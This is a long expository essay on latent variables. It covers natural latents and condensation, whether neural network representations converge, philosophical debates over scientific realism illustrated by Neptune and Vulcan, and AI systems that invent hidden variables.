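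If visitors to an archive asked only one question at a time, the best system would be a separate notebook for each question. But when a visitor asked about both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, the clerk would have to fetch two copies of the same material on differential equations. Putting that material in a third notebook, tagged for both subjects, avoids the duplication. Ordinary compression doesn't favor this arrangement, because it only minimizes the total length of the archive. It usually produces a file that one has to unpack before answering anything.

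In the version with probabilities, the questions are called given variables and the notebooks are latents. A latent's tags are its contribution set, the given variables that it helps to determine. Each given variable must be recoverable from the latents that contribute to it. If Y_A is the latent with contribution set A, the cost of a question about a set Q of given variables is the conditioned score:

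score(Q) = sum of H(Y_A | latents above Y_A), over every A that overlaps Q

The latents "above" Y_A are those whose contribution sets strictly contain A. The entropies are conditional on them because the clerk always fetches these more general notebooks too, so the more specific ones needn't repeat their contents. The score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the variables in Q, because the fetched latents determine those variables. A perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every Q.

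Jan Kirchner's *Elementary Condensation* (2026) gives a small example. A fair coin flip determines whether the topic is animals or tools. Each of three words is then equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The table shows how many bits each of three ways to organise this information requires.

| Words asked about | Joint entropy | No shared latent | Topic contributes to all three words | Topic contributes to words 2 and 3 |
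|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the system in which the topic contributes to all three words is perfect. In the last column, word 1 needs its own copy of the topic, so the topic counts twice toward any question about word 1 and another word.

A larger example has 36 points on a plane, in four clusters that form two groups. The clusters all have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals. One model generates the points in order, each depending on all the earlier ones. It scores perfectly on a question about all 36 points but poorly on a question about the last one, because that point depends on the 35 before it. A neural network that turns one long random vector into all the points scores poorly on almost every question except the one about all 36.

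A better model has a latent for the shared shape, one for the centre of each group, one for the centre of each cluster, and one for each point's remaining deviation. Its scores are close to the minimum for most questions. It isn't a perfect condensation, because that requires every given variable to determine all the latents that contribute to it, and a single point determines its cluster's centre only roughly.

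Under Eisenstat's objectivity theorem, if two agents perfectly condense the same given variables, then for any contribution set, one agent's latents for that set and above, taken together, determine the other agent's latents for that set and above. The agents may still divide the information differently between levels. For example, one might store the position of each cluster's centre, while the other stores its distance and direction from the centre of the group. Either agent can work out what the other has stored by also using the group's centre. A version of the theorem for imperfect condensations limits the remaining uncertainty, though working out one agent's latents from the other's may also require some neighbouring latents.

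### How the two theories fit together

Every natural latent gives a condensation in which the natural latent Λ contributes to all the observables and each observable has its own latent for the remaining detail. The score for a set Q is then H(Λ) plus the sum of H(X | Λ) over the observables X in Q. Because of mediation, this equals the joint entropy of Q and Λ. Because of redundancy, Λ adds nothing to the entropy of Q, so the score is the minimum. If the two conditions hold only approximately, the score exceeds the minimum by at most the sum of their errors. In Kirchner's example, the topic is a natural latent over the three words.

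In the other direction, any group of observables in a perfect condensation has a bundle of shared latents, meaning all those that contribute to two or more of the observables. Given the bundle, the observables are independent, and an agent can work out the bundle even if any one observable is missing. This second condition is weaker than redundancy. For the four error-free gauges, the bundle consists of the load and the temperature, which any three gauges determine but no single gauge does. The bundle is a full natural latent only if everything shared by some of the observables is shared by all of them. The agreement between two natural latents is therefore a special case of the objectivity theorem.

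Demski also says that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wants to explain only what different agents have in common. But Demski notes that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this view, since it too picks out a correct set of latents when its conditions hold.

### Exact cases are rare

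*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) describes two people watching the same room through cameras in opposite corners. One per cent noise rules out an exact natural latent, even though the contents of the room seem to be exactly what the two feeds share.

If two gauges each read high half the time and agree 99% of the time, no quantity that varies can be computed with certainty from each gauge separately. An exactly redundant latent therefore carries no information about the readings. But a latent that makes the gauges exactly independent once it is known must carry at least 0.99 bits about them. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) identifies the first limit with Gács–Körner common information and the second with Wyner common information, two older measures from information theory. An exact natural latent exists only if the two measures are equal,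 which they aren't for typical distributions, including bell curves with an imperfect correlation. An approximate natural latent for the gauges is easy to find. If Alice uses the first gauge's reading as her latent, mediation is exact and the redundancy error is only 0.08 bits.

A looser definition of a natural latent allows some uncertainty about the latent even when an agent knows both observables. It requires that either observable give as much information about the latent as both together. Combined with mediation, this means that knowing any one of the three variables makes the other two independent. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell suggest searching data for such triples. They also gave a proof that whenever a latent of the looser kind exists, so does one of the stricter kind with errors at most nine times as large,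 but one step was invalid.

Lorell published a new proof in a follow-up post, *Redux* (August 2026). The proof was written in the proof-checking language Lean with the help of language models. It replaced the factor of nine with 1,771, which other researchers soon reduced to 96. Numerical tests suggest that the best possible factor is about 2. If the looser errors total 0.001 bits, a factor of 96 guarantees a stricter latent with a total error below 0.1 bits, while a factor of 1,771 guarantees only that the error is below 1.8 bits, which is more than the load's entire entropy.

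Perfect condensation can also be impossible, and Demski notes that sometimes even approximate condensation is impossible. Suppose gauges 1 and 2 are independent, each high half the time, and a third gauge reads high when the first two disagree. Any two of the three gauges are independent, so no varying latent can be computed from either one alone, and a perfect condensation can't contain a shared latent. Each gauge must then have its own 1-bit latent, which makes 3 bits in total. But the three readings together contain only 2 bits, because any two determine the third.

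The version of condensation that uses specific strings of text instead of probabilities has another difficulty. Recording a coin flip takes at least one binary digit even if heads has a probability of 0.99999, so adding a latent for the coin's bias can shorten the description only if each given variable contains several flips. Demski's *Condensation & Relevance* (2026) proposes weighting symbols differently when measuring a string's length, but does not work out the details.

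### When the agents start from different places

Both theories assume that the agents agree on how to divide their observations into variables. In the example with four error-free gauges, if Alice compares gauges 1 and 3 with gauges 2 and 4, the natural latent has 2 bits because each pair shows both the load and the temperature. If she compares gauges 1 and 2 with gauges 3 and 4, the natural latent is empty because the pairs have nothing in common. Temperature is a natural latent when the variables are regions containing many molecules, but not when they are single molecules, because one molecule's speed gives little information about it. According to Demski, Eisenstat avoids calling the given variables "observables" because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme.

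Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee also assumes that the agents make the same predictions, and small differences can break it. Their earlier post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample with a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, so only about 50 bits of evidence would convert either to the other's view. Yet Alice's natural latent contains all million bits of the message and Bob's is empty, though both satisfy the conditions for a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit.

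Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix. If both agents construct their latents by resampling the observables in a particular way, they roughly agree on what each value of a latent implies about the observables, though they still disagree about which values are likely. The general bound they proved is weak, especially when there are many observables. A commenter on the post asked whether the result is a problem, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers divide up a whole subject.

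The assumption of equal predictions matters for AI systems because they may predict better than people do. Suppose a system has learned something the people using the machine don't know, that all twenty gauges share a power supply and every needle drops to low when it fails. In the system's model, the load no longer makes the two groups of ten independent, so it isn't a natural latent.

But the central theorem can still apply when people's concept doesn't satisfy mediation. It requires only that the system's latent satisfy mediation and that people's concept be redundant under the system's probabilities. If those probabilities are accurate, people can check redundancy by estimating the load from each group of gauges and counting how often the estimates agree. Frequent agreement implies that the system's latents nearly determine the estimate. The estimate can still be wrong, because a power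 failure makes both groups indicate a light load.

According to a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's paper, people could send an AI system to gather evidence, then use such a translation to read the value of their own concept from the system's latents without seeing the evidence themselves. The comment adds that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine, and the theorem gives no guarantee about those.

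### Many scales, and the cost of computing

Two agents' latents match one to one only if the latents' contribution sets clearly differ in size or membership. A picture of a tree might have one latent for the tree's overall shape, which contributes to every patch that shows the tree, and one for each branch. If a branch takes up much of the tree, an agent may be unable to infer the overall shape without looking at that branch, and two agents may disagree about what belongs to the overall shape and what belongs to the branch.

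Some systems have structure at every scale, with no gaps where agents would naturally divide them. Consider a random walk of 1,000 steps, each one unit to the left or right. Given the walker's position at any step, the path before that step is independent of the path after it. One agent might store the position at step 500, then at the midpoint of each half, and so on, while another starts by cutting the walk at steps 400 and 600. Neither choice is better, and the agents' unobserved variables don't match one to one. But each of one agent's variables is roughly determined by a few of the other's. The positions at steps 400 and 600 fix the position at step 500 to within about 7 units, compared with 22 from the starting point alone. Magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism have a similar structure, with patches of every size nested inside one another.

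Neither theory accounts for how much computing a translation takes, either. If Bob stores a long description in encrypted form, his latent determines Alice's description, but she may have no practical way to recover her description from it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Demski criticises condensation for counting only the retrieval of information, and regards its filing system as artificial. If a visitor could combine several questions into one, the best system would again store a separate answer for each question, with no shared concepts. Demski suggests penalising storage as well, which would restore the reason to share material.

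Kirchner has made a first attempt to apply condensation to language models, by scoring features that several methods extracted from the models' internal activity. A sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are only occasionally active, achieved 86% of the best possible improvement on artificial data with seven planted concepts, and did better than the other methods on the opening words of children's stories. On a task where the model had to recognise which of 50 words had been repeated, the autoencoder used up its features on individual words, and principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, scored better.

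No method found shared concepts in random passages from the web. Kirchner suggests this might be because the given variables were words at fixed positions, and that grammatical phrases might work better. These experiments show that the score can distinguish methods. They don't test the objectivity theorem, since Kirchner did not check whether two representations with good scores contain the same concepts.

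### Do trained networks converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. They compared networks by checking whether items that are close together in one network's representation are also close together in another's. More capable networks had more similar representations, and better language models matched vision models more closely. But the similarity between language and vision models reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong.

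According to *Representing Beauty* (2025), later studies mostly confirmed that models' representations become more alike as their performance improves. Researchers have also translated between the internal vectors of different models without training on matched examples, which suggests that the vectors are arranged similarly overall.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes two possible reasons for convergence. One is that training favours simple representations. The other is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so a network trained on more tasks can use fewer of them. The paper also notes that it is unclear how far the convergence hypothesis holds.

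Critics reply that the networks converge because they learn from the same human sources. People took the photographs and wrote the text, and they chose to record the same kinds of things in both. A vision model and a language model could therefore both form a concept of a car even if not every intelligent system would need one. The evidence that vision models share features is best for simple features such as edge detectors, which are close to the optimal way to encode any natural image. There is less evidence for complex concepts. Critics also doubt that there is a single model of reality to converge on. Physicists describe light as rays at one scale and as waves at another, and a network trained only on simulations of protein folding might form concepts that match none of the usual ones.

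*Representing Beauty* answers the argument about shared data with evidence that artificial networks and human brains form similar representations. But people selected and produced the training data, so this similarity can't show whether the networks have learned the structure of the world or the structure of human records of the world. Successful translation without matched examples can't show this either if the models learned from similar text.

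The argument about shared data weakens the Platonic hypothesis more than it weakens the theory of natural latents, which already assumes that the agents share observables. If that theory is right, we can expect people and AI systems to share concepts as long as the systems learn from human text and images. We have less reason to expect this of a system that learns mostly from other sensors or from simulations.

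## Does a useful unobserved variable have to be real?

A latent variable can fit the data, be identifiable and appear in many agents' models without representing anything real. Philosophers of science have long argued about when an unobserved thing is useful enough to justify believing it exists, and we can read their answers as competing rules for an agent that posits unobserved variables. Two episodes from astronomy are a good test of these rules, because the same astronomer used the same reasoning in both and was right only once.

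### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, even after astronomers allowed for the pull of the other known planets. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. Johann Galle received Le Verrier's prediction in Berlin on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune that night, less than a degree from the predicted position.

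Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from predictions. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and in 1859 Le Verrier found that it moved 38 arcseconds (38/3,600 of a degree) per century more than the known planets could explain. He suggested that one or more small bodies were orbiting inside Mercury's path. A country doctor then reported seeing a black dot cross the Sun, and in 1860 Le Verrier announced a new planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, especially during eclipses, but never confirmed a sighting. In 1915 Albert Einstein derived the modern figure of 43 arcseconds per century from general relativity, without an extra planet.

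Astronomers could infer little about the unseen planet from either orbit. For a small planet well inside Mercury's orbit, the effect depends roughly on its mass times the square of its distance from the Sun, so a planet half as far out with four times the mass would fit equally well. Le Verrier had a similar problem with Neptune. He was right about which direction to look, but he put its average distance from the Sun at 36 times the Earth's, when the true figure is 30, and its mass at about twice the real value.

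### The argument from success

Scientific realists believe that the unobservable things in successful theories probably exist, more or less as described. In 1975 Hilary Putnam called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". The discovery of Neptune shows why this argument is appealing. If nothing had been pulling on Uranus, it would have been an extraordinary coincidence for astronomers to find a planet where the calculation predicted.

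Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, replied with a list of once-successful theories whose central terms, as far as we now know, referred to nothing. The list includes theories of the humours in ancient medicine, the crystalline spheres in ancient astronomy, phlogiston (a substance that burning materials supposedly gave off) and caloric (a supposed fluid of heat). The hardest case for realists is the ether, the medium in which light waves were supposed to travel. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory predicted a bright spot at the centre of a circular disc's shadow, and a test found it. James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy.

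Theories about real things can also fail. Laudan notes that the atomic theory did so badly in the eighteenth century that most chemists gave it up, and that continental drift was unsuccessful for about thirty years. Vulcan would be a weak addition to his list of successful theories about things that don't exist, because the Vulcan hypothesis never yielded a prediction that astronomers confirmed. The discovery of Neptune would be a stronger addition, because Le Verrier calculated the planet's position using a gravitational force, and general relativity has no such force.

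Some realists claim only that some of a successful theory's terms refer to real things. Laudan answers that these realists then can't say which terms to keep when a new theory replaces the old one. Others restrict the claim to "mature" sciences, but Laudan objects that they usually define a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones, which makes the claim true by definition.

More recent realists believe only in the parts of a theory that its successful predictions depended on. For example, one can derive the bright spot by adding up waves, without saying what medium the waves travel through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Realism and Theory Change in Science* treats which parts of theories tend to survive as a central question in the debate. But the essential parts are much easier to pick out in hindsight, and an agent deciding what to believe today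 needs a rule it can apply before the theory changes.

The argument from success also depends on how common real posits are to begin with, as the philosopher Colin Howson pointed out. Suppose that one in a hundred posits that scientists might try is real, that 95% of theories with real posits succeed, and that 5% of the others succeed by luck. A successful theory's posit then has about a 16% chance of being real. If half of the posits are real, that chance rises to 95%. We can't tell from Laudan's list how common real posits are, because it doesn't count the successful theories whose posits have survived.

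### Believing only in what someone could see

Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) defends constructive empiricism, the view that science aims at empirically adequate theories. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true. A scientist who accepts a theory works with it and believes it is empirically adequate, but can remain agnostic about any unobservable things it posits.

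The case for this view rests partly on caution. A true theory is also empirically adequate, so adequacy is at least as probable as truth. Believing the theory true doesn't expose it to any further tests either, since any observation that counts against its truth also counts against its adequacy. Van Fraassen explains the success of science by selection. Current theories fit the data because scientists discarded the theories that didn't, just as mice run from cats because the mice that didn't run died out. Realists reply that selection explains why the surviving theories fit past observations, but not why a particular theory keeps fitting new observations.

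Van Fraassen also objects that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. For example, nineteenth-century astronomers tried to explain the extra motion of Mercury's orbit with Vulcan, a swarm of smaller bodies, a slightly flattened Sun and a change to Newton's law, but none of them had thought of the right explanation. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that the extra motion would follow if gravity weakened with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. But the same law would turn the Moon's orbit by about 140 extra arcseconds per century, and the Moon's observed motion later ruled that out.

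Van Fraassen calls something "observable" if a person could see it unaided from the right place. Planets count, because an astronaut could fly close enough to look. A constructive empiricist who accepted Le Verrier's theory of Uranus would therefore have believed in Neptune as firmly as any realist, and would have made the same mistake about Vulcan. Constructive empiricists and realists disagree about things nobody could see, such as gravitational forces and curved spacetime.

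For an artificial agent, the result depends on whose senses set the boundary between observable and unobservable. If the agent's own sensors set it, an agent with four gauges should be agnostic about the load on its machine, even though a technician could open the machine and see it. This rule is far more sceptical than van Fraassen's. Paul Churchland raised a related problem by imagining humanoids with electron microscopes for eyes, who could see things that we can only infer.

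### Believing in what works as a tool

Ian Hacking became a realist after hearing about an experiment at Stanford. Physicists were looking for quarks, which carry a fraction of an electron's charge, by suspending a supercooled ball of niobium in a magnetic field and gradually changing its charge. When Hacking asked how they changed it, a physicist said they sprayed the ball with positrons to raise the charge or electrons to lower it. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

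This view, called entity realism, allows belief in a thing without belief in the theories about it. In *Experimentation and scientific realism*, an essay first published in the early 1980s, Hacking (1997) argues that the best evidence for unobservable things is that experimenters regularly manipulate them to investigate something else. Physicists built working devices that used electrons while their theories of the electron kept changing. According to a passage quoted in *Reference, Success and Entity Realism*, Hacking preferred this kind of evidence because he suspected that no argument about how well theories represent the world could ever settle the dispute over realism.

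Entity realism handles Le Verrier's errors well, since Neptune could be real even though much of what he believed about its orbit was false. Its standard of evidence is harder to apply in astronomy. Astronomers had observed Neptune for 143 years before anyone could do anything with it. In 1989, flight controllers used the planet's gravity to bend the path of the Voyager 2 probe towards its moon Triton.

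Hacking accepted something like this consequence for more distant objects. He argued for a "modest antirealism" about astronomy in a discussion of gravitational lenses, which are massive objects that bend the light of things behind them. Shapere (1993) replied in *Discussion* that neither Hacking's scientific arguments nor his philosophy supports that conclusion.

Critics also think the standard counts too many things as real. Engineers steer "holes" through semiconductors and build transistors that rely on them, but a hole is only a place where an electron is missing. Someone could reply that holes are real in the way a gap in traffic is. But then "real" means little more than "reliably usable", and an agent that passes the spraying test still doesn't know what kind of thing it is manipulating.

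### Believing in relations

In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall proposed structural realism, which holds that successful theories are right about how things are related but often wrong about what the things are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Structural Realism*, he tried to account for both the argument from success and Laudan's list.

Worrall's main example is the change from Fresnel's ether to Maxwell's electromagnetic field. Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects. If light arrives at an angle i and continues into the glass at an angle r, the reflected share, for one of the two directions of polarisation, is

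sin²(i − r) / sin²(i + r)

For ordinary glass and light arriving at 45 degrees, r is about 28 degrees and the share is 9.2%. Fresnel thought the equation described vibrations in an elastic solid that filled space. Maxwell's theory has no such solid, but it keeps the same equation, and so the same structure, to describe electric and magnetic fields.

Few changes of theory are this tidy. Newton's equations survive in general relativity only as very good approximations. The motion they fail to explain is less than a ten-millionth of Mercury's total motion around the Sun.

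A more serious problem goes back to 1928, when the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. In logic, any set of pairs is a relation. So for any three objects, such as a shoe, a spoon and a river, there is a relation that holds between the shoe and the spoon, between the spoon and the river, and between nothing else. If we know only that some relation arranges three things in a chain, we therefore know only that there are three things. In general, if we claim that a structure exists without saying which relations have it, we claim only that there are enough objects to form it.

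A theory's Ramsey sentence, which replaces every theoretical term with "something", can be trivially true. For example, there is some quantity that, added to the pull of the known planets, gives Mercury's actual path, because one can define it by subtracting the calculated path from the observed one. The equivalent claim about Uranus is true for the same reason. Structure alone therefore can't distinguish Neptune, which exists, from Vulcan, which doesn't. Similarly, the existence of a latent that makes some readings independent doesn't show whether that latent is a load or a copy of the readings.

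Structural realists can reply that only natural or causal relations count. This restores content to their claim, but it also means saying something about what the relations are, and it is no longer clear how much of the original modesty remains. (A similar difficulty arises when researchers try to read variables off a neural network's activity.)

### Things that nobody will observe again

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a photon sent into empty space. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, eventually nothing that happens to the photon can ever affect the sender. Yudkowsky argues that the sender should still believe the photon exists, because its disappearance would require an exception to well-tested laws such as the conservation of energy.

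Yudkowsky's argument relies on measuring a theory's simplicity by the length of a computer program that simulates the world, not by the memory the program needs. There are about 2¹⁰⁰ programs of around 100 bits, so a theory of that length needs about 100 bits of supporting evidence. Adding a billion galaxies that obey the same equations doesn't lengthen the program, but adding a rule that photons vanish when nobody can reach them does. He therefore distinguishes between "implied" invisible things, which follow from laws we already have reason to believe, and "additional" ones, which we would have to assume separately.

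An exception is anything whose details the theory needs to make its predictions. A planet's orbit takes six numbers to describe, and its mass takes a seventh. At ten bits per number, an unseen planet would add 70 bits to the theory. Including its effect on Uranus or Mercury would have to save at least that many bits in describing the observations.

The case for an unobserved thing is only as secure as the laws that imply it. Given Newton's law and what astronomers knew about the Sun and the planets, Mercury's orbit seemed to imply an unseen mass, such as the proposed planet Vulcan. But that inference required the law to be exact to better than one part in ten million, and it wasn't. The photon's continued existence is a safer inference because it doesn't depend on such fine details. Almost any law that might replace the present ones would also imply it.

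Yudkowsky's practical example is a spaceship that sets out to found a colony too far away to ever send a message back. Whether the launch is worth the effort depends on whether the colonists will exist. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, he uses a similar ship to argue that a statement can be true without being testable.

A constructive empiricist can also believe in the ship in Yudkowsky's example, because van Fraassen's standard covers everything observable, including what nobody happens to observe, and the colonists could see their own ship. The example instead counts against a stricter view, that a belief is meaningful only if it makes a difference to the believer's own future observations.

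### What a test score commits psychologists to

Psychologists can't observe intelligence or extraversion directly. They can fit models that include such variables, but a good fit is weak evidence that the variables are real. Borsboom and colleagues cite a demonstration that coin tosses, scored as if they were answers to test questions, fit a standard model of ability perfectly. They also cite a proof that a model with five continuous factors implies the same averages and correlations as a model with six distinct types of people. Those statistics therefore can't show whether the "Big Five" personality traits are five traits or six personality types.

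They nevertheless argue that anyone who uses these models is committed to realism. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test. The model gives a probability that Jane is actually more intelligent, which makes sense only if there is a fact for the tester to be wrong about. Using Bayesian statistics doesn't avoid this commitment, because a prior distribution over the possible values of a latent variable already assumes, with probability 1, that the variable has one of those values.

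Borsboom and colleagues reject the idea that a latent variable is just the test score, because every test would then measure something different, and adaptive tests, which give each person different questions, could not compare people at all. They also consider the view that a "true" model is merely one that fits. Some models with one latent variable fit exactly as well as models with two correlated ones, so if fit were all that mattered, a researcher could assume there is only one latent variable and then estimate the correlation between two.

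They admit that they have shown only that realism is the natural interpretation, not the only one. An opponent could say that being wrong about John and Jane means that a longer test would reverse their order. But someone would then have to decide which questions belong on the longer test, usually by whether they measure the same latent variable.

Even a real latent variable might not be a cause within any one person. Suppose 70% of people at John's level of ability answer a certain question correctly. Each of them might have a 70% chance of getting it right, or 70% might always get it right and 30% always get it wrong. A single round of testing can't distinguish these possibilities. A latent variable model can support the claim that differences in intelligence cause differences in scores across a population without implying that Einstein's intelligence caused Einstein's answers. The philosopher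 Naftali Weinberger objected that a latent variable that is a cause at all must be a cause within individuals. Borsboom (2017), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits this argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind using such models.

In *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*, Godman (2024) sees a dilemma for psychology as a whole. The field's latent variables predict well enough to count as scientific categories by one common standard. But they come largely from comparisons between people, while most psychologists and philosophers expect psychological categories to describe individual people.

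### Identifiability without true latents

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose dropping the assumption, usual in identifiability theorems, that the world has true latent variables. They write about interpretability, the study of what happens inside language models, where nobody has a list of the true concepts to check results against. They take an identifiability result to show which structure one can reliably recover, not which entities exist.

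On this reading, latent variables are coordinates. A map can describe a location by its distances east and north or by a distance and a direction, and neither choice is truer. Independent component analysis can also be formulated without hidden sources, as a search for the combinations of the data that are as independent of each other as possible.

The unobserved variables one can recover depend on the available interactions, which Joshi and colleagues call affordances, a term from the psychologist James Gibson. A magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an unmagnetised one, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the texts a researcher uses, no analysis of those texts can separate the model's representations of the two. Two descriptions that match under every available interaction count as equivalent.

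Newman's objection is weaker against this version of structuralism than against Worrall's, because the structure here includes the results of specific operations, such as changing part of a network's activity and watching its output. An arbitrary relation invented after the fact to fit the data would not predict the results of new operations.

The drawback is that the equivalence holds only for the experiments done so far. In 1859, Mercury's orbit alone could not distinguish Vulcan from a slight change in the law of gravity. Data about the Moon and photographs of eclipses later counted against both. An astronomer who had concluded in 1859 that there was no fact about whether Vulcan existed would have had no reason to take those photographs. Joshi and colleagues' proposal is accurate about what an identifiability theorem proves, but an agent still has reason to keep investigating what the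 theorem leaves open.

### Which decisions depend on the answer

Under any of these views, an agent may compute with a latent variable, and in ordinary forecasting the views lead to the same actions. An astronomer in 1870 could have improved predictions for Mercury by adding 38 arcseconds per century to the tables, whatever the cause was. Galle, too, would have had reason to look through his telescope under any of these views.

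The advice differs when a plan depends on the posited object existing. If the same astronomer had launched a probe and relied on Vulcan's gravity to steer it, the probe would have missed its target. An agent that follows the argument from success might have risked the launch because Newton's theory had worked so well for Neptune. A follower of Hacking would first have wanted a small trial in which Vulcan moved something. A structural realist would have trusted the correction to Mercury's orbit but not the existence of Vulcan.

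They also disagree about what to keep when a better theory arrives. A realist tries to find the old entities in the new theory, and a structural realist tries to recover the old equations as a special case. An entity realist keeps the entities people have learned to use, and a constructive empiricist needs to keep only the correct predictions about observable things. A realist would have spent years looking for the optical ether, which a structural realist could have given up at once.

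Constructive empiricists and realists also disagree about what to do when no possible observation could distinguish two models. A constructive empiricist can simply use the more convenient one. A realist thinks at most one is true and keeps some probability on each, which matters if the models differ about something the agent values.

The disagreement matters most when an agent's goals concern the unobserved variable itself. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of value to spare an animal a pain that would be worth 10 units to prevent, and a theory that posits the pain has a 90% chance of fitting everything observable about the animal. A realist who gives the pain itself a probability of 80% expects to gain 7 units and acts. Van Fraassen allows an agnostic's probability for something unobservable to be vague, ranging from zero to the probability that the theory fits everything observable.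 The agnostic's expected result then ranges from a loss of 1 unit to a gain of 8, so its beliefs don't settle whether it should act.

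## What unobserved variables do AI systems form in practice?

Some AI programs have an explicit step that adds a new variable to their vocabulary, much as an astronomer posits a planet on purpose and at a known time. Most current systems have no such step, so researchers have to find out after training whether anything inside the network represents something outside it.

### Programs that add variables explicitly

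Gary Drescher proposed a learning program called the schema mechanism in *Suggestions for Genetic A. I* (1980) and developed it in *Made-up minds* (1989), a thesis that became a book in 1991. The program models the infant described by the psychologist Jean Piaget, who starts with only sensations and movements and has to invent the idea of an object. Its knowledge consists of schemas, each of which predicts the result of a particular action in a particular context.

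Suppose reaching to the left touches something on 10% of attempts, and nothing the infant can currently see or feel predicts which attempts will succeed. But an attempt made soon after a success works 90% of the time. When a schema is unreliable overall but consistent over short periods, the program creates a "synthetic item", a new variable that stands for whatever condition makes the schema work. The program then learns to estimate whether the item is on. A successful reach turns it on, and it stays on for about as long as such conditions have usually lasted. The program may also learn to predict it from other signs, such as an earlier glimpse of something on the left.

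The item can therefore be on when the infant neither sees nor touches anything, which is a first step towards the idea that objects persist. In simulation, Drescher's program reproduced several early milestones in this development. But the rule detects only that some lasting condition exists. A touch sensor that stuck for a few seconds after each contact would produce the same runs of success, and the program would have to reach in other directions to tell the difference.

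Logic programming has a similar technique called predicate invention. Programs that use it learn if-then rules from examples, and a predicate is a property or relation that the rules mention. A program given only who is whose father or mother needs four rules to define "grandparent" and eight to define "great-grandparent". If it invents a relation that covers both fathers and mothers, it needs two rules for the new relation and one each for "grandparent" and "great-grandparent". People would call the new relation "parent", but the program represents it only as a new symbol.

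"Parent" can always be replaced with its explicit definition, like specific gravity in Hempel's example. Other invented predicates are harder to remove. In 1952 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that adding new predicates can usually turn an infinite but mechanically listable set of axioms into a finite one, a rough counterpart to Craig's theorem.

The Apperception Engine, which Richard Evans and colleagues described in *Making sense of sensory input* (2019), invents predicates to explain sequences of sensor readings. It searches for a short theory consisting of objects, their initial states, and rules for how the states change and what the sensors show in each state. In one example, two sensors each repeat the pattern on, on, off, one step apart, and some of the readings are missing. An "on" reading doesn't determine what comes next, so no rule that uses only the current reading can work.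 The engine's theory has three invented states that repeat in a cycle. The first two produce "on" and the third produces "off". The theory reproduces every reading and fills in the missing ones.

Many theories fit a short sequence, including a list of the readings. The engine therefore also requires a theory to meet several "unity conditions", for example that its rules connect each moment to the next. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020) reports that performance fell noticeably when any one of these conditions was removed. The engine did much better than neural networks in every domain the researchers tried, and people can read the theories it produces. But its input sequences contained fewer than 300 bits each, far less than a photograph.

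### Counting the variables in a video

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), Boyuan Chen and colleagues used neural networks to work out how many variables a physical system has, without specifying the variables in advance. They first trained a network to predict the next frames of a video and estimated how many independent dimensions its internal activity had. A second network then compressed that activity into that many numbers, which they called neural state variables.

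One of the systems was a double pendulum, an arm that swings from the end of another arm. Physicists describe it with four variables, the angle and angular velocity of each arm. The method also found four variables, and it found six for a version with an elastic arm, whose length and rate of stretching also vary. These variables were enough to predict future frames accurately.

Two of the four variables roughly matched the arms' angles, but the researchers couldn't match the other two to any quantity they tried, including velocities and energies. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) notes that state variables are not unique, so a video can show how many there are without showing which ones. The count also depends on the method. Two methods the paper compares gave 4.02 and 3.52 for the double pendulum, and 6.00 and 4.46 for the elastic one.

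Constraining the variables a system learns makes them easier to use. In *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), variables learned without constraints formed a highly disorganised space, while requiring them to change smoothly produced orderly trajectories. But smoothness alone doesn't select angles and velocities over other smooth combinations of them.

### Beliefs about a hidden source

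Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked what a network must represent to do this well. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on symbols from small artificial sources with hidden states. An ideal predictor would keep a probability for each hidden state and update these probabilities, together called a "belief state", after every symbol.

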